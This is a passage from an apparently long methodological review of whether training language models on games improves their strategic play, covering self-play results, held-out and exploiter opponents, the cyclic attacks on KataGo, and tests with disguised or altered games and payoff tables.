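This makes the headline result hard to interpret. Training on all three games raised the six-game average by 40.8 points, to 59.5%, but the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% without this training. The 1.9-point gap could be due to chance unless each model played a very large number of games.

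The similar averages weaken the claim that the result required strategic training, but they don't prove that the game training taught only format. The instruction-tuned model had much broader training, yet a day of self-play on three simple games brought a base model to the same level. The two models may also have reached that level in different ways. Repairing the base model's invalid moves would show how much of the 40.8 points remains.

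The problem is clearest in Pig Dice, where training on tic-tac-toe alone raised the win rate from 0.2% to 97.6%. On each turn, a player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the points, but they lose that turn's points if they roll a 1.

Invalid answers are one possible cause of the base model's collapse. Another is that the model always chooses to roll again, which is a valid move. A player who never stops rolling will almost always roll a 1 before reaching the target, and so will hardly ever keep any points. To fix this, a model only has to learn that it must stop at some point, which is closer to learning a rule than a strategy.

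The 97.6% win rate is also suspicious, because luck matters so much in Pig Dice that even a perfect player would lose far more than 2.4% of games against a sensible opponent. Gemini probably played very badly or often gave invalid answers, in which case any player that avoided basic errors could win nearly every game.

Liu and colleagues also had specialists, each trained on one game, play each other. Each had the advantage at its own game, with reported win rates of 57.5% for tic-tac-toe, 64.2% for Kuhn Poker and 62.7% for negotiation. This is a better comparison than the one with the base model, because every specialist had practised giving valid moves in at least one game. It shows that some of the learning was specific to the game, although that learning could still include details such as how to write a legal bet.

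The 2025 version also tested the models on Liar's Dice, a bluffing game that none of them had trained on. The model trained on all three games won 51.4% of its games, which Liu and colleagues described as a sign of emergent capabilities that no single training game had produced. The specialists did much worse. The poker specialist won 24.9% and the tic-tac-toe specialist won 31.4%, even though Kuhn Poker is the training game most like Liar's Dice. If knowledge of bluffing had driven the results, the poker specialist should have been ahead. The multi-game model may simply have become better at following unfamiliar rules after practicing with three different sets.

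### Win rates during training

Training curves are even easier to misread, because the opponent may change along with the model. Liu and colleagues measured how often their self-play model beat a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. They take this as evidence that the opponent kept up with the model.

A model that learned nothing would also win about half its games, since it would be playing an identical copy. A model that improved steadily would stay close to 50% too, because 16 steps of training make only a small difference. If each copy won 51.7% of its games against the one from 16 steps earlier, and these advantages added up as Elo ratings assume, the model at step 384 would beat the starting model about 84% of the time. But if beating the previous copy didn't mean beating older ones, the model at step 384 might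 have no advantage over the starting model.

A model's win rate against a recent copy of itself can show that the two are evenly matched, but not that either is improving. Measuring progress requires an opponent that stays the same. That opponent could be either the starting model, if its invalid moves are repaired, or a fixed outside program.

The model that trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had such an opponent. Its rise from 0% to 62.5% could have come from exploiting Gemini, as Liu and colleagues believe, but it could also have come from learning to make valid moves or from getting better at poker in general. The published figures, which include 37.5% at step 128, are all multiples of 12.5%, so each could come from as few as eight games.

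Format learning is a serious possibility here because errors decided many of the games early in training. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a player that chose random legal moves instead of Gemini, it failed to learn. They explain that the random player never made an invalid move, so the model could win only by finishing the game without an error, which it almost never did. Gemini sometimes made invalid moves, which gave the model a few wins to learn from.

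Kuhn Poker is small enough for researchers to test the exploitation claim directly. They could estimate the model's probability of betting, calling or folding with each card and calculate its exploitability at each stage of training. If exploitability grew while the win rate against Gemini rose, the model was adapting to Gemini in ways that other opponents could exploit. If exploitability fell, the model was becoming harder for any opponent to beat.

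Liu and colleagues instead rely on tests of maths and general reasoning, where the self-play model beat the Gemini-trained model by 5 points on maths and 3 on general reasoning. This is a good reason to prefer self-play for improving reasoning, but it is only indirect evidence about poker, because a model could improve at poker in general without getting better at maths.

### What the reasoning tests add

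The reasoning tests are important to SPIRAL's argument because they contain no games. Six of the eight tests cover maths, and two cover science and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.0% on them before self-play and 44.5% after self-play on all three games. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the average to 43.4%.

The copy trained to imitate games played by the larger Qwen3-32B reached 39.7%, a gain of 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 from self-play. Because the imitating copy also practised writing out its reasoning and answering in a fixed format, the remaining 4.8 points are harder to attribute to format learning. But this difference doesn't cleanly measure the value of self-play, because the two models learned from different games of different quality.

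The base model's score is also less reliable than it looks. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model trained on Kuhn Poker scored 76.4% in both versions of the paper. The base model scored 65.8% in the 2025 version and 73.4% in the 2026 version, which cut the apparent gain from 10.6 points to 3.0. The base model hadn't changed, so Liu and colleagues must have tested it differently. Base models are sensitive to how they are tested, and a fine-tuned model can look much better simply because the test suits it.

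To explain how poker could help with maths, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search for common patterns in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 maths solutions. During training, the share in which the model calculated an expected value rose from 15% to 78% for games and from 12% to 28% for maths solutions. These increases fit the idea that the model carried a habit over from poker to maths, but they don't show that the habit caused the better scores. The game transcripts also came mainly from wins, so they can't show whether the model reasoned the same way when it lost.

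The gains also depended on the starting model. The average rose by 10.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 8.0 for Octothinker-8B-Base, both base models, but by only 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. In the 2025 version, a DeepSeek model already trained to reason rose from 59.7% to 61.7%.

These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it is what we would expect if much of the benefit came from teaching a raw model to write out its reasoning and finish with a usable answer. Liu and colleagues hold a related view, that self-play strengthens reasoning patterns a pretrained model already has. Their results support the claim that self-play on simple games can improve a raw model's answers to maths questions, and that it did so more than imitation. They provide little evidence about strategic capability, because a maths question has no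 opponent.

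## Does the gain survive opponents the model has not met?

Strategic capability involves dealing with other players, so the most direct test is to change the players. Testing against held-out opponents, which were not used to train the model or to choose which version to report, can show whether the model learned more than its training opponents' habits.

### Melting Pot

Researchers test image classifiers on images that were not used in training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, applied the same rule to agents that learn by interacting with one another. Other teams had already used held-out opponents in single games such as StarCraft II. Melting Pot provided a benchmark for doing so across many kinds of games, from pure competition to pure cooperation.

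It divides each test into two parts. The "substrate" is the game world: its map, objects and rules. The "background population" is a set of ready-made players that fill some of the seats. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background population only during the test, when they can no longer train. The score is the average reward of the developers' agents only.

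The number of unfamiliar agents also varies, with trained agents making up most of the group in some tests and only a few of its members in others. Leibo and colleagues compare this to making self-driving cars. A company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with both.

The benchmark began with over 80 such tests. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 250, across more than 50 game worlds. They warn that agents trained together can become increasingly specialised in one another's behaviour, which looks like progress until they are tested with unfamiliar agents. In the 2021 experiments, agents that learned to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with strangers than agents that learned to maximise their own reward, a weakness that training scores would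 not reveal.

A standard opponent that was absent from fine-tuning can still be familiar to a language model if the pretraining text described it. Melting Pot's agents, by contrast, had to learn even the rules of the game by playing. Testing the base model against the same opponent helps, because the base and fine-tuned models have the same pretraining text.

### How to hold opponents out

The list of test opponents should be final before training starts. It should give each opponent's exact version and settings, and the number of games, with each side moving first in half of them. A team that draws up the list afterwards can leave out an opponent the model did badly against, perhaps for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

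The list should also include different kinds of opponents, because each kind can miss something.

| Kind of opponent | Why include it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | Its rule is known, so researchers can calculate the best possible score | A single trick may beat it every time |
| Solver or search program | It punishes mistakes that other language models overlook | A weak model may lose every game before and after training, which hides small improvements |
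| Model from another developer | It has different habits from the training partner | It may have read much of the same text, and the developer may update it |
| People | They adapt and try unexpected moves | They are slow and expensive, so the number of games is usually small |

Next, the developers need a separate set of opponents for choosing which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to report. Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints that each have a 50% chance of beating a test opponent. If each plays 100 games, the best will win about 59 on average through luck alone. If the team picks that checkpoint and reports its score from the same games, it will report a gain that doesn't exist.

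A test opponent can influence a result without being used in training if researchers use it to choose between versions of a model. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of their model against different partners and compared the versions' average win rates against four test opponents. The self-play version, which had not trained against any of the four, did best, so they used self-play for their main experiment and reported the results against the same four opponents. Liu and colleagues created a similar problem when they chose their SPIRAL checkpoint by its results against a model closely related to the test opponent.

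After training, the base model and the fine-tuned model should both play every opponent on the list. Evaluators can then compare how much training raised the win rate against familiar opponents with how much it raised the win rate against unfamiliar ones. Comparing only the fine-tuned model's win rates against the two groups could mislead, because the unfamiliar opponents may be better players.

The report should then give the result against each opponent, along with the mean and the worst result. A model that wins 90% of its games against each of three opponents and 10% against a fourth has the same mean as one that wins 70% against all four, but it loses most of its games against the fourth. The worst result is usually too low because it is the lowest of several noisy results. If a model's true win rate is 60% against each of ten opponents and it plays 100 games against each, its worst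 result will be about 52% on average. Replaying that match and counting only the new games removes the bias.

### Why a copy or a sibling is a weak test

A copy of the model has the same habits and blind spots. If neither player ever tries a certain kind of attack, their games can't show how the model would respond to it. Testing against earlier checkpoints or other models trained on the same games has this problem to a lesser degree.

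Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of opponent matters. Their model, trained by self-play on six games, won 77% of games against its own base model. The table gives both models' average win rates against the other opponents, counting a draw as half a win. The search program chooses its moves by simulating up to 1,000 continuations of the game.

| Opponent | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain in points |
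|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 54.8% | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 64.8% | 22.8 |
| Random play | 52.4% | 70.2% | 17.7 |
| Search program | 5.8% | 10.6% | 4.8 |

The gain against GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is good evidence that the model learned more than how to beat itself, although fewer invalid moves could explain part of the gain. An average over games or opponents can hide failures. Against the search program, most of the small gain came from Kuhn Poker, where the win rate rose from 20.9% to 45%, and the model won no games of Connect Four or Nim before or after training. Against random play at Kuhn Poker, its win rate fell slightly, from 39.1% to 35%.

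*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), an older experiment with full-scale poker, found a larger reversal. It fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B to imitate a solver's decisions in Texas hold'em. The fine-tuned model chose the solver's action in 80.6% of test positions, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4. Three checkpoints of the model then played each other for 50,000 hands per pair. The final checkpoint beat the earliest by 50.9 big blinds (the basic unit of betting) per hundred hands, and the middle one by 24.8. Among human players, a win rate of 5 to 9 big blinds per hundred hands is exceptional.

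The final checkpoint lost to GPT-4 by 22.2 big blinds per hundred hands. Zhuang and colleagues traced much of the loss to "donking", which means betting into the opponent who was the aggressor in the previous round. Good players rarely do this, and the training data was built on the assumption that both sides play well, so the fine-tuned model was poorly prepared to respond. GPT-4 won every hand in which it made such a bet.

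The match lasted only 1,000 hands, so the size of the loss means little. Results in this form of poker commonly have a standard deviation of around 100 big blinds per hundred hands, which would give a standard error of about 30 for the whole match, more than the margin of the loss. The explanation for the loss is stronger evidence. Imitating a solver teaches a model what to do in positions that arise when both players play well, and an opponent who plays badly can lead the game into other positions. Matches between checkpoints could not reveal this weakness because all three had learned from the same data.

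### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents in hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues included several kinds of opponent. Three training opponents followed simple rules. One favoured a particular action, another learned which action had paid best, and a third, called win-stay, lose-shift, repeated a choice that won and switched after a loss. The other three formed a ladder. ToM0 estimates how often its opponent picks each action, ToM1 allows for an opponent that is making such estimates, and ToM2 goes one level further. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend.)

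In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned from 9,600 decisions in games against these six opponents. The label for each decision was the action that would have won the round. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues gave a version of the model that already had imitation training 600 reinforcement learning updates in games against the same six opponents. They tested each trained model in 20 new matches of 50 rounds.

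| Model | Opponent | Met in training? | Points as seeker | Points as hider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | ToM2 | No | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| After imitation | ToM2 | Yes | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| After imitation | GPT-5.4 | No | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | ToM2 | Yes | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | ToM3 to ToM5 | No | −1.8 to 0.0 | −1.2 to +0.5 |
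| After reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 | No | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The equilibrium policy in this game is to toss a coin, which averages 0 points against any opponent in either role. The untrained model did much worse than that against ToM2, so ToM2 must have been exploiting some pattern in the model's choices. Imitation training improved the model's score as seeker by 15.8 points, but only to about the level of tossing a coin.

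The score of −14.7 against GPT-5.4 suggests that the model had not become unpredictable in general. It won only about 35% of rounds as hider, when choosing at random would have won half. We would need the untrained model's score against GPT-5.4 to tell whether training helped or hurt, but the result does show that breaking even with ToM2 was a poor predictor of performance against a new opponent.

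The score against win-stay, lose-shift is much higher, at +38.3, but anyone who spots this opponent's rule can predict its every move. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model with no training on the game, scored 48 points in each of 20 matches against it, losing only one round per match. There is also no score from before the reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the +38.3 the training produced.

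Xie and colleagues tested the model at three stages of reinforcement learning. Between 100 and 600 updates, its score as hider rose from +25.1 to +33.4 against win-stay, lose-shift but fell from −7.3 to −17.5 against GPT-5.4, as one would expect if it were specialising in its training opponents. As seeker, however, it improved from +29.6 to +38.3 against win-stay, lose-shift and from −14.1 to −8.6 against GPT-5.4. These figures come from a single training run, so the opposite trends may not recur in another.

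The results also show why the test list needs different kinds of opponent. The model roughly broke even with ToM3, ToM4 and ToM5, which were absent from training but are higher levels of a series whose lower levels it had trained on. GPT-5.4, which is not part of that series, beat it easily in both roles. A team that had held out only the three ToM opponents would have missed this weakness and could have concluded that the model coped well with unfamiliar opponents.

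### Five seen and five unseen opponents

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between familiar and unfamiliar opponents in its main results. The game was capture the flag between two teams of three simulated boats. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that controlled the boats, and an automatic search kept the versions that scored well. The model itself did not play, and its weights never changed. The study therefore does not directly test whether fine-tuning makes a model more strategic, but it is a clear example of what held-out opponents can reveal.

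The final programs played 20 games against each of ten opponents. Five had served as opponents during the search and five had not. Li and colleagues compared their own system, FAMOU, with two existing ones and ran each three times. These are the average win rates when all three systems used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| System | Five seen opponents | Five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
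| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

ShinkaEvolve did best of the three systems against the seen opponents, but it was more than 27 points behind FAMOU against the unseen ones. The ten unseen opponents may have been harder or easier than the seen ones, but all three systems faced the same ten, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why ShinkaEvolve's score fell so much further than FAMOU's.

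Li and colleagues attribute FAMOU's advantage to a changing set of training opponents. Whenever the search found a new best program, FAMOU added it to the opponents that later programs had to beat. FAMOU also gave more weight to the hardest opponent and retested promising programs over more games. When Li and colleagues removed any one of these features, the overall score fell. However, they ran each variant only once and didn't report the drops separately for seen and unseen opponents, so it is uncertain which feature helped against opponents it had not met.

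All ten opponents were scripted programs, and some of the unseen ones shared ideas with the seen ones, such as dividing up roles by auction. A 2026 competition was a tougher test because other teams had written the rival programs. FAMOU's program came first in the round robin on physical hardware and third in simulation, so it also succeeded against opponents its developers had not picked.

### Opponents trained to beat the model

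Even a varied list of opponents may leave out the one that would beat the model by the most. Researchers can search for that opponent by freezing the model under test and using reinforcement learning to train another player, the exploiter, to beat it. Because the model no longer changes, the exploiter can treat it as part of the game and learn by trial and error. The exploiter then plays a fresh set of games against the model, and its average winnings measure how badly the model can lose to it.

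A model's best response is the opponent strategy that wins the most against it. When a game is too large to compute the best response exactly, *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes learning an approximate one. This gives only a lower bound on the model's exploitability, because a better exploiter might win more.

A player who always picks paper in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1. An exploiter that has learned to play scissors half the time and choose at random otherwise wins an average of 0.5 per round against this player, which shows that the player's exploitability is at least 0.5, half the true value. If the exploiter had learned nothing and played at random, the estimate would be 0, but that would not be evidence that the player was hard to exploit.

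Poker researchers also use local best response, which takes less computation. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes the method for a player whose strategy is known. At each decision, the exploiter works out which hands that player might hold and chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that both sides will only check or call for the rest of the hand. Because it looks just one action ahead, it can't plan a bluff over several rounds and may miss much of what a best response would win.

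Any opponent that beats the model gives a lower bound on its exploitability, even one not trained to do so. The reinforcement-learned model scored −17.5 points per match as hider against GPT-5.4. Because the value of hide-and-seek is 0, the model's exploitability is at least about 17.5 points per match, or 0.35 per round. Xie and colleagues give a 95% interval of −20.3 to −15.0 for the score, allowing for chance across matches. An exploiter trained specifically against this model might win considerably more.

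How hard it is to learn to exploit a player also matters. In a game like Go, which has no luck or hidden information, a perfect opponent would beat a fixed player every time if it could lead that player into even one decisive mistake. So a beginner and a champion can have the same exploitability. *Approximate exploitability* suggests measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat each player, which can tell the two apart.

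The fairest version of this test would train one exploiter against the base model and another against the fine-tuned model, with the same method and amount of training. Researchers would first need to repair the base model's invalid moves, or its exploiter could win just by waiting for one. If the fine-tuned model loses less, or takes longer to beat, that is good evidence that fine-tuning made it harder to exploit. Each exploiter would need to be trained with several random seeds, since an exploiter can fail because its own training went badly.

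### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. Its neural network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and the program can improve on the network's first choice by searching ahead. Researchers measure search in "visits". With one visit per move, the program relies on the network alone.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The program won all 1,048 games against KataGo's latest network playing without search. Search barely helped, and the program still won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It used the cyclic attack, which involves a group of stones that forms a ring on the board. KataGo misjudges the danger to such a group and can lose all of it at once.

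KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Against a network released in May 2023, the original exploiter won only 118 of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 with search. The researchers then trained the exploiter further against the new networks, and it learned to beat them too. It still used a cyclic attack, but in the game they show, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

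The same thing happened again in 2024. The developer added positions from two more exploiters in February, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another cyclic attack that uses a larger, oblong ring. The attack won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits per move. That is much less than the first exploiter's 97%, and the researchers think the defence may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But KataGo had still not learned that ring-shaped groups in general can be in danger.

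KataGo had played a huge number of games against itself and could beat the best human players, but none of this had exposed the weakness. A very strong player can still be exploitable, because ordinary opponents, including copies of the player, may never create the positions in which it fails. A language model that beats a list of held-out opponents may have the same kind of weakness. The failed defences also show that testing an improved model against the old exploiter isn't enough. Researchers need to retrain the exploiter after every change to the model, or they may learn only that the model can stop one particular attack.

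A model can lose to a trained exploiter and still have strategic capability. KataGo, for example, is an excellent Go player despite its blind spot. If a fine-tuned language model beats a varied set of unfamiliar opponents more often than its base model does, the training has probably taught it something general, even if an exploiter can still beat it. Testing against an exploiter matters most for the stronger claim that the model will hold up against someone studying it for weaknesses, as an opponent in a real negotiation or market might.

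## Does the gain survive when a familiar game is altered?

A language model can beat a new opponent at a game whose standard strategy it has memorized. Many books and websites explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually with the conclusion that a rational player defects. A model that has learned to associate the game's name with defection can defect without using the payoffs. Researchers check for this by altering the game and seeing whether the model's play changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

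*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues, from Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, that memorisation can't explain how models play. The models faced opponents and situations they couldn't have met before, they had distinct styles, and their written reasons changed as they noticed patterns. This rules out recall of a memorised match, but the models could still have applied a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the opponent's last move. Many texts describe tit-for-tat, and a player can use it unchanged against an unfamiliar opponent.

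### What each alteration tests

| Alteration | What a player who works from the payoffs should do | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New names for the game or its actions | Play the same way | The model may recognise the game anyway |
| Actions listed in a different order | Choose the same actions | A preference for one position in the list can look like a strategy |
| Payoffs shifted or rescaled | Play the same way | A player who ignores the payoffs also passes |
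| Payoffs changed so that the right answer differs | Change its play | An old habit may happen to suit the new payoffs |
| More actions | Solve the larger game | Failure may come from the length or format of the answer |

Shifting and rescaling means replacing every payoff *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. In hide-and-seek, with *a* = 10 and *b* = 3, the seeker would get 13 for a match and −7 otherwise, instead of +1 and −1. Whichever choice was better for the seeker before is still better, so the equilibrium is still to toss a coin.

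### New names and a new order

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) disguises tic-tac-toe as a number game. Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. In a square with rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is tic-tac-toe without the board. A harder disguise adds 5 to every number and raises the target to 30.

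Six models each played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent. The score was the share of moves that a perfect player could have made, leaving out positions where every legal move was equally good. These are the results for three of the models, with the share of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe in the harder disguise:

| Model | Good moves, ordinary game | Good moves, harder disguise | Named the game in disguise |
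|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% |

The other three models did as well or better when the game was disguised. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game least often of the three and played it best, which is hard to explain by recall alone. But the simpler disguises did little to hide the game. In the version where numbers must add up to 15, all three models in the table named tic-tac-toe in more than 90% of summaries, and a model may recognise a game without mentioning it. The models also wrote more per move as the disguises became harder, so a model's score can stay steady even though it is doing more work.

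Changing the order of the actions in a prompt can affect a model's choices more than changing names does. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve small open models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and other classic games. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, which had cooperated in 85% of rounds, and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. But in the three games with enough runs for a significance test, presenting the same information differently had a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons.

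*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports a related bias. Switching the action labels A and B barely changed how accurately models inferred the opponent's strategy, but the models still gave the letter A too much probability. Stating the model's belief about the opponent in the prompt removed much of this bias. Testers can also shuffle the actions' names and order in every game, so that a bias toward one letter or position isn't mistaken for strategy.

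### Payoff tables without names

Those experiments tested finished models, so they can't measure what game training added. Nie and colleagues tested a model before and after training on anonymous payoff tables. In a 3×3 table, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and the number in that cell is the row player's gain and the column player's loss. The model had to give equilibrium probabilities for both players' actions.

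Nie and colleagues report that the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered textbook games perfectly but solved only 34% of the anonymous 2×2 tables and 18% of the 3×3 tables. Showing it three solved examples cut those rates to 10% and 2%. The researchers conclude that the model had been recalling answers by name and that the examples encouraged it to copy a pattern.

The drop is large, but recall may not explain all of it. Textbook questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma require one action, while the anonymous tables require two sets of probabilities in a strict format. The games in random tables can also be harder. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on all 144 two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. As the games became more complex, equilibrium play declined about as much in several models (correlations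 of −0.40 to −0.42) as in people (−0.44), but much less in a reasoning model (−0.18). A cleaner test of recall would give the model the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs with and without the game's name.

Nie and colleagues then trained the model only on 2×2 and 3×3 tables, using a fresh random table each time so that it couldn't memorise answers. One version learned to imitate a solver's equilibrium. The other was given no solutions and received a higher reward when its answer was less exploitable.

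### What counts as a solution

Nie and colleagues score an answer by adding the exploitability of the row policy to that of the column policy and dividing the sum by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs in the table. A perfect answer scores 0, and a score below 0.10 counts as a success.

In hide-and-seek, payoffs run from −1 to +1, so the divisor is 4. If both players pick the first action 60% of the time, each can lose 0.2 points per round to an opponent who best exploits this, and the score is 0.4 / 4 = 0.10, which just fails. At 59% they would pass. Players can therefore succeed by being close to equilibrium, without matching it exactly.

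In the main results, the model also gets four attempts at each table, and only the best one counts. The tester picks the best attempt by calculating the exploitability of all four, which a player in a real game couldn't do. The table compares these results with single attempts and with two simple rules: uniform play, and pure maximin, which always picks the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. The figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

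| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, best of four | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Uniform play | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pure maximin | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Imitation, best of four | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Imitation, one attempt | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Exploitability reward, best of four | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |
| Exploitability reward, one attempt | 77% | 50% | 21% | 7% |

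Imitation and reward training both helped on table sizes not used in training. On 5×5 tables, the base model solved none with a single attempt, and the imitation model solved 33%. Reward training averaged 37% with four attempts, but results varied widely between runs.

The comparison with maximin is less impressive. Maximin gives only one answer per table, so it should be compared with a single attempt by each model. On that basis, the imitation model leads by just 5 points on 5×5 tables and 2 points on 7×7, and it trails on 6×6, with 23% against 28%. The reward-trained model trails at every size listed except 2×2.

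That doesn't mean the imitation model learned only maximin. All the players faced the same tables, so if the model solved 61% of the 5×5 tables in four attempts and maximin solved 28%, the model solved at least 33% of the tables that maximin didn't solve, measured as a share of all the tables. It can find answers that the simple rule misses, but not reliably on the first attempt. It would also be useful to know the model's single-attempt success rate on the tables where maximin fails.

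### Does the answer stay the same when it should?

Nie and colleagues also tested the trained model on changes that shouldn't affect its success. They shuffled the table's rows and columns, and separately shifted and rescaled the payoffs. The model's reward, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.019 to 0.054 after shuffling and 0.029 to 0.044 after shifting or rescaling. They take this as evidence that the model learned a general procedure rather than a habit tied to positions in the table.

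The changes are small, although 0.05 is half the margin between a perfect answer and a failure. More importantly, uniform play would pass these checks without any error, because it gives the same answer to every table of a given size and none of these changes makes that answer more or less exploitable. The checks are therefore informative only alongside the success rates, which show that the trained model does far better than uniform play on small tables.

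### Small games inside large tables

Both trained versions fail on random tables with about twelve actions per player. This could be because the prompt is too long, because the answer needs too many numbers, or because the calculation is too hard. Nie and colleagues tried to separate these causes.

The researchers first added irrelevant text to 3×3 problems until the prompts were as long as those for 12×12 tables. The model still solved 83% of them, compared with 7% of real 12×12 tables in the same test, so prompt length alone didn't cause the failure.

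They then hid a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 table. Every new row gave the row player a lower payoff than the lowest in the original game, so the row player had no reason to choose one. Once those rows were ruled out, every new column was worse for the column player than any original column. Game theorists call such actions dominated. The full table therefore has the same equilibrium as the small game, with zero probability on the added rows and columns.

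The imitation model solved 95% of these padded tables and 97% when the padding extended them to 20×20. The reward-trained model solved 90% at 12×12 in the one run tested. When the same 3×3 block was in the corner of an otherwise random 12×12 table, the imitation model solved only 6% and the reward-trained model 2%. The base model solved no tables of either kind.

An answer to a padded table still needs twelve probabilities per player, so the number of probabilities can't by itself explain why the models failed on true 12×12 tables. On the padded tables, the models had learned to discard bad actions and solve what was left. They weren't just solving the small block wherever they found it, since that would have failed on the random padding in the same way.

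The padding was easy to spot, though. A model could ignore rows full of unusually low numbers without comparing actions one by one. A stricter test would add rows that are only slightly worse than an existing row and keep all the numbers within the original range. This would also fix a scoring problem. The score divides by the range of payoffs, which the padding widens, so the same mistake in the 3×3 game counts for less in a padded table.

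A model can learn to format its answer for a larger game without learning to solve the game. When Nie and colleagues trained the imitation model on tables with three to five actions, its success on 7×7 tables rose to 62%, but it could no longer produce a readable list of twelve probabilities for 12×12 tables. Another version, trained to write out its working, produced readable answers for 93% of the 12×12 tables but solved only 4%.

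Larger tables aren't always harder. If the payoffs are drawn from a bell curve instead of a range of whole numbers, good and bad payoffs tend to average out in a large table, and playing uniformly becomes nearly as good as playing the equilibrium. At 20×20, uniform play solved every such table, while the imitation model solved 37%. A high score on large random games is therefore hard to interpret without the score for uniform play.

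### Is solving a payoff table strategic play?

A player's best choice in these tables depends on what the other player does, so solving them requires some strategic reasoning. In a zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit a player who follows the equilibrium.

But the model writes both players' policies in one reply, and a standard method called linear programming can do the same calculation. The model has no opponent, so it doesn't have to notice anyone's habits, decide whether to exploit them, or cope with someone who is adapting to it. It also doesn't have to carry out the policy, which may be difficult because, as Yang noted, language models are poor at making random choices. In a negotiation, it would have to work out what the other side wants, because it wouldn't be given a table of payoffs.

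The experiment is good evidence that training can improve one part of strategic play, calculating a safe policy from known payoffs, and that some of the improvement carries over to larger tables. Nie and colleagues limit their claim to this kind of game.

### When the right answer changes

Recall is easiest to detect when a familiar game is changed so that its well-known answer is wrong. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested language models on altered versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors.

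In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 4 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 1. One altered version kept the payoffs but took its action names from another well-known game, the Stag Hunt. A second kept the original names but used the Stag Hunt's payoffs, which are 6 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 4 for the defector and 1 for the other. With these payoffs, cooperating becomes the better reply to a cooperator, while defecting is still the better reply to a defector.

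The table shows the average points each model earned over 16 rounds against another instance of itself, using the basic prompt. Each match took place five times. Georgousis and colleagues appear to have swapped two sets of published totals, because the totals listed for the renamed game are often 96 points, but two players who always cooperated in that game could earn only 64 each. The table corrects for this.

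| Model | Original game | New names | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 |
| *Both players always cooperate* | 64 | 64 | 96 |
| *Both players always defect* | 32 | 32 | 32 |

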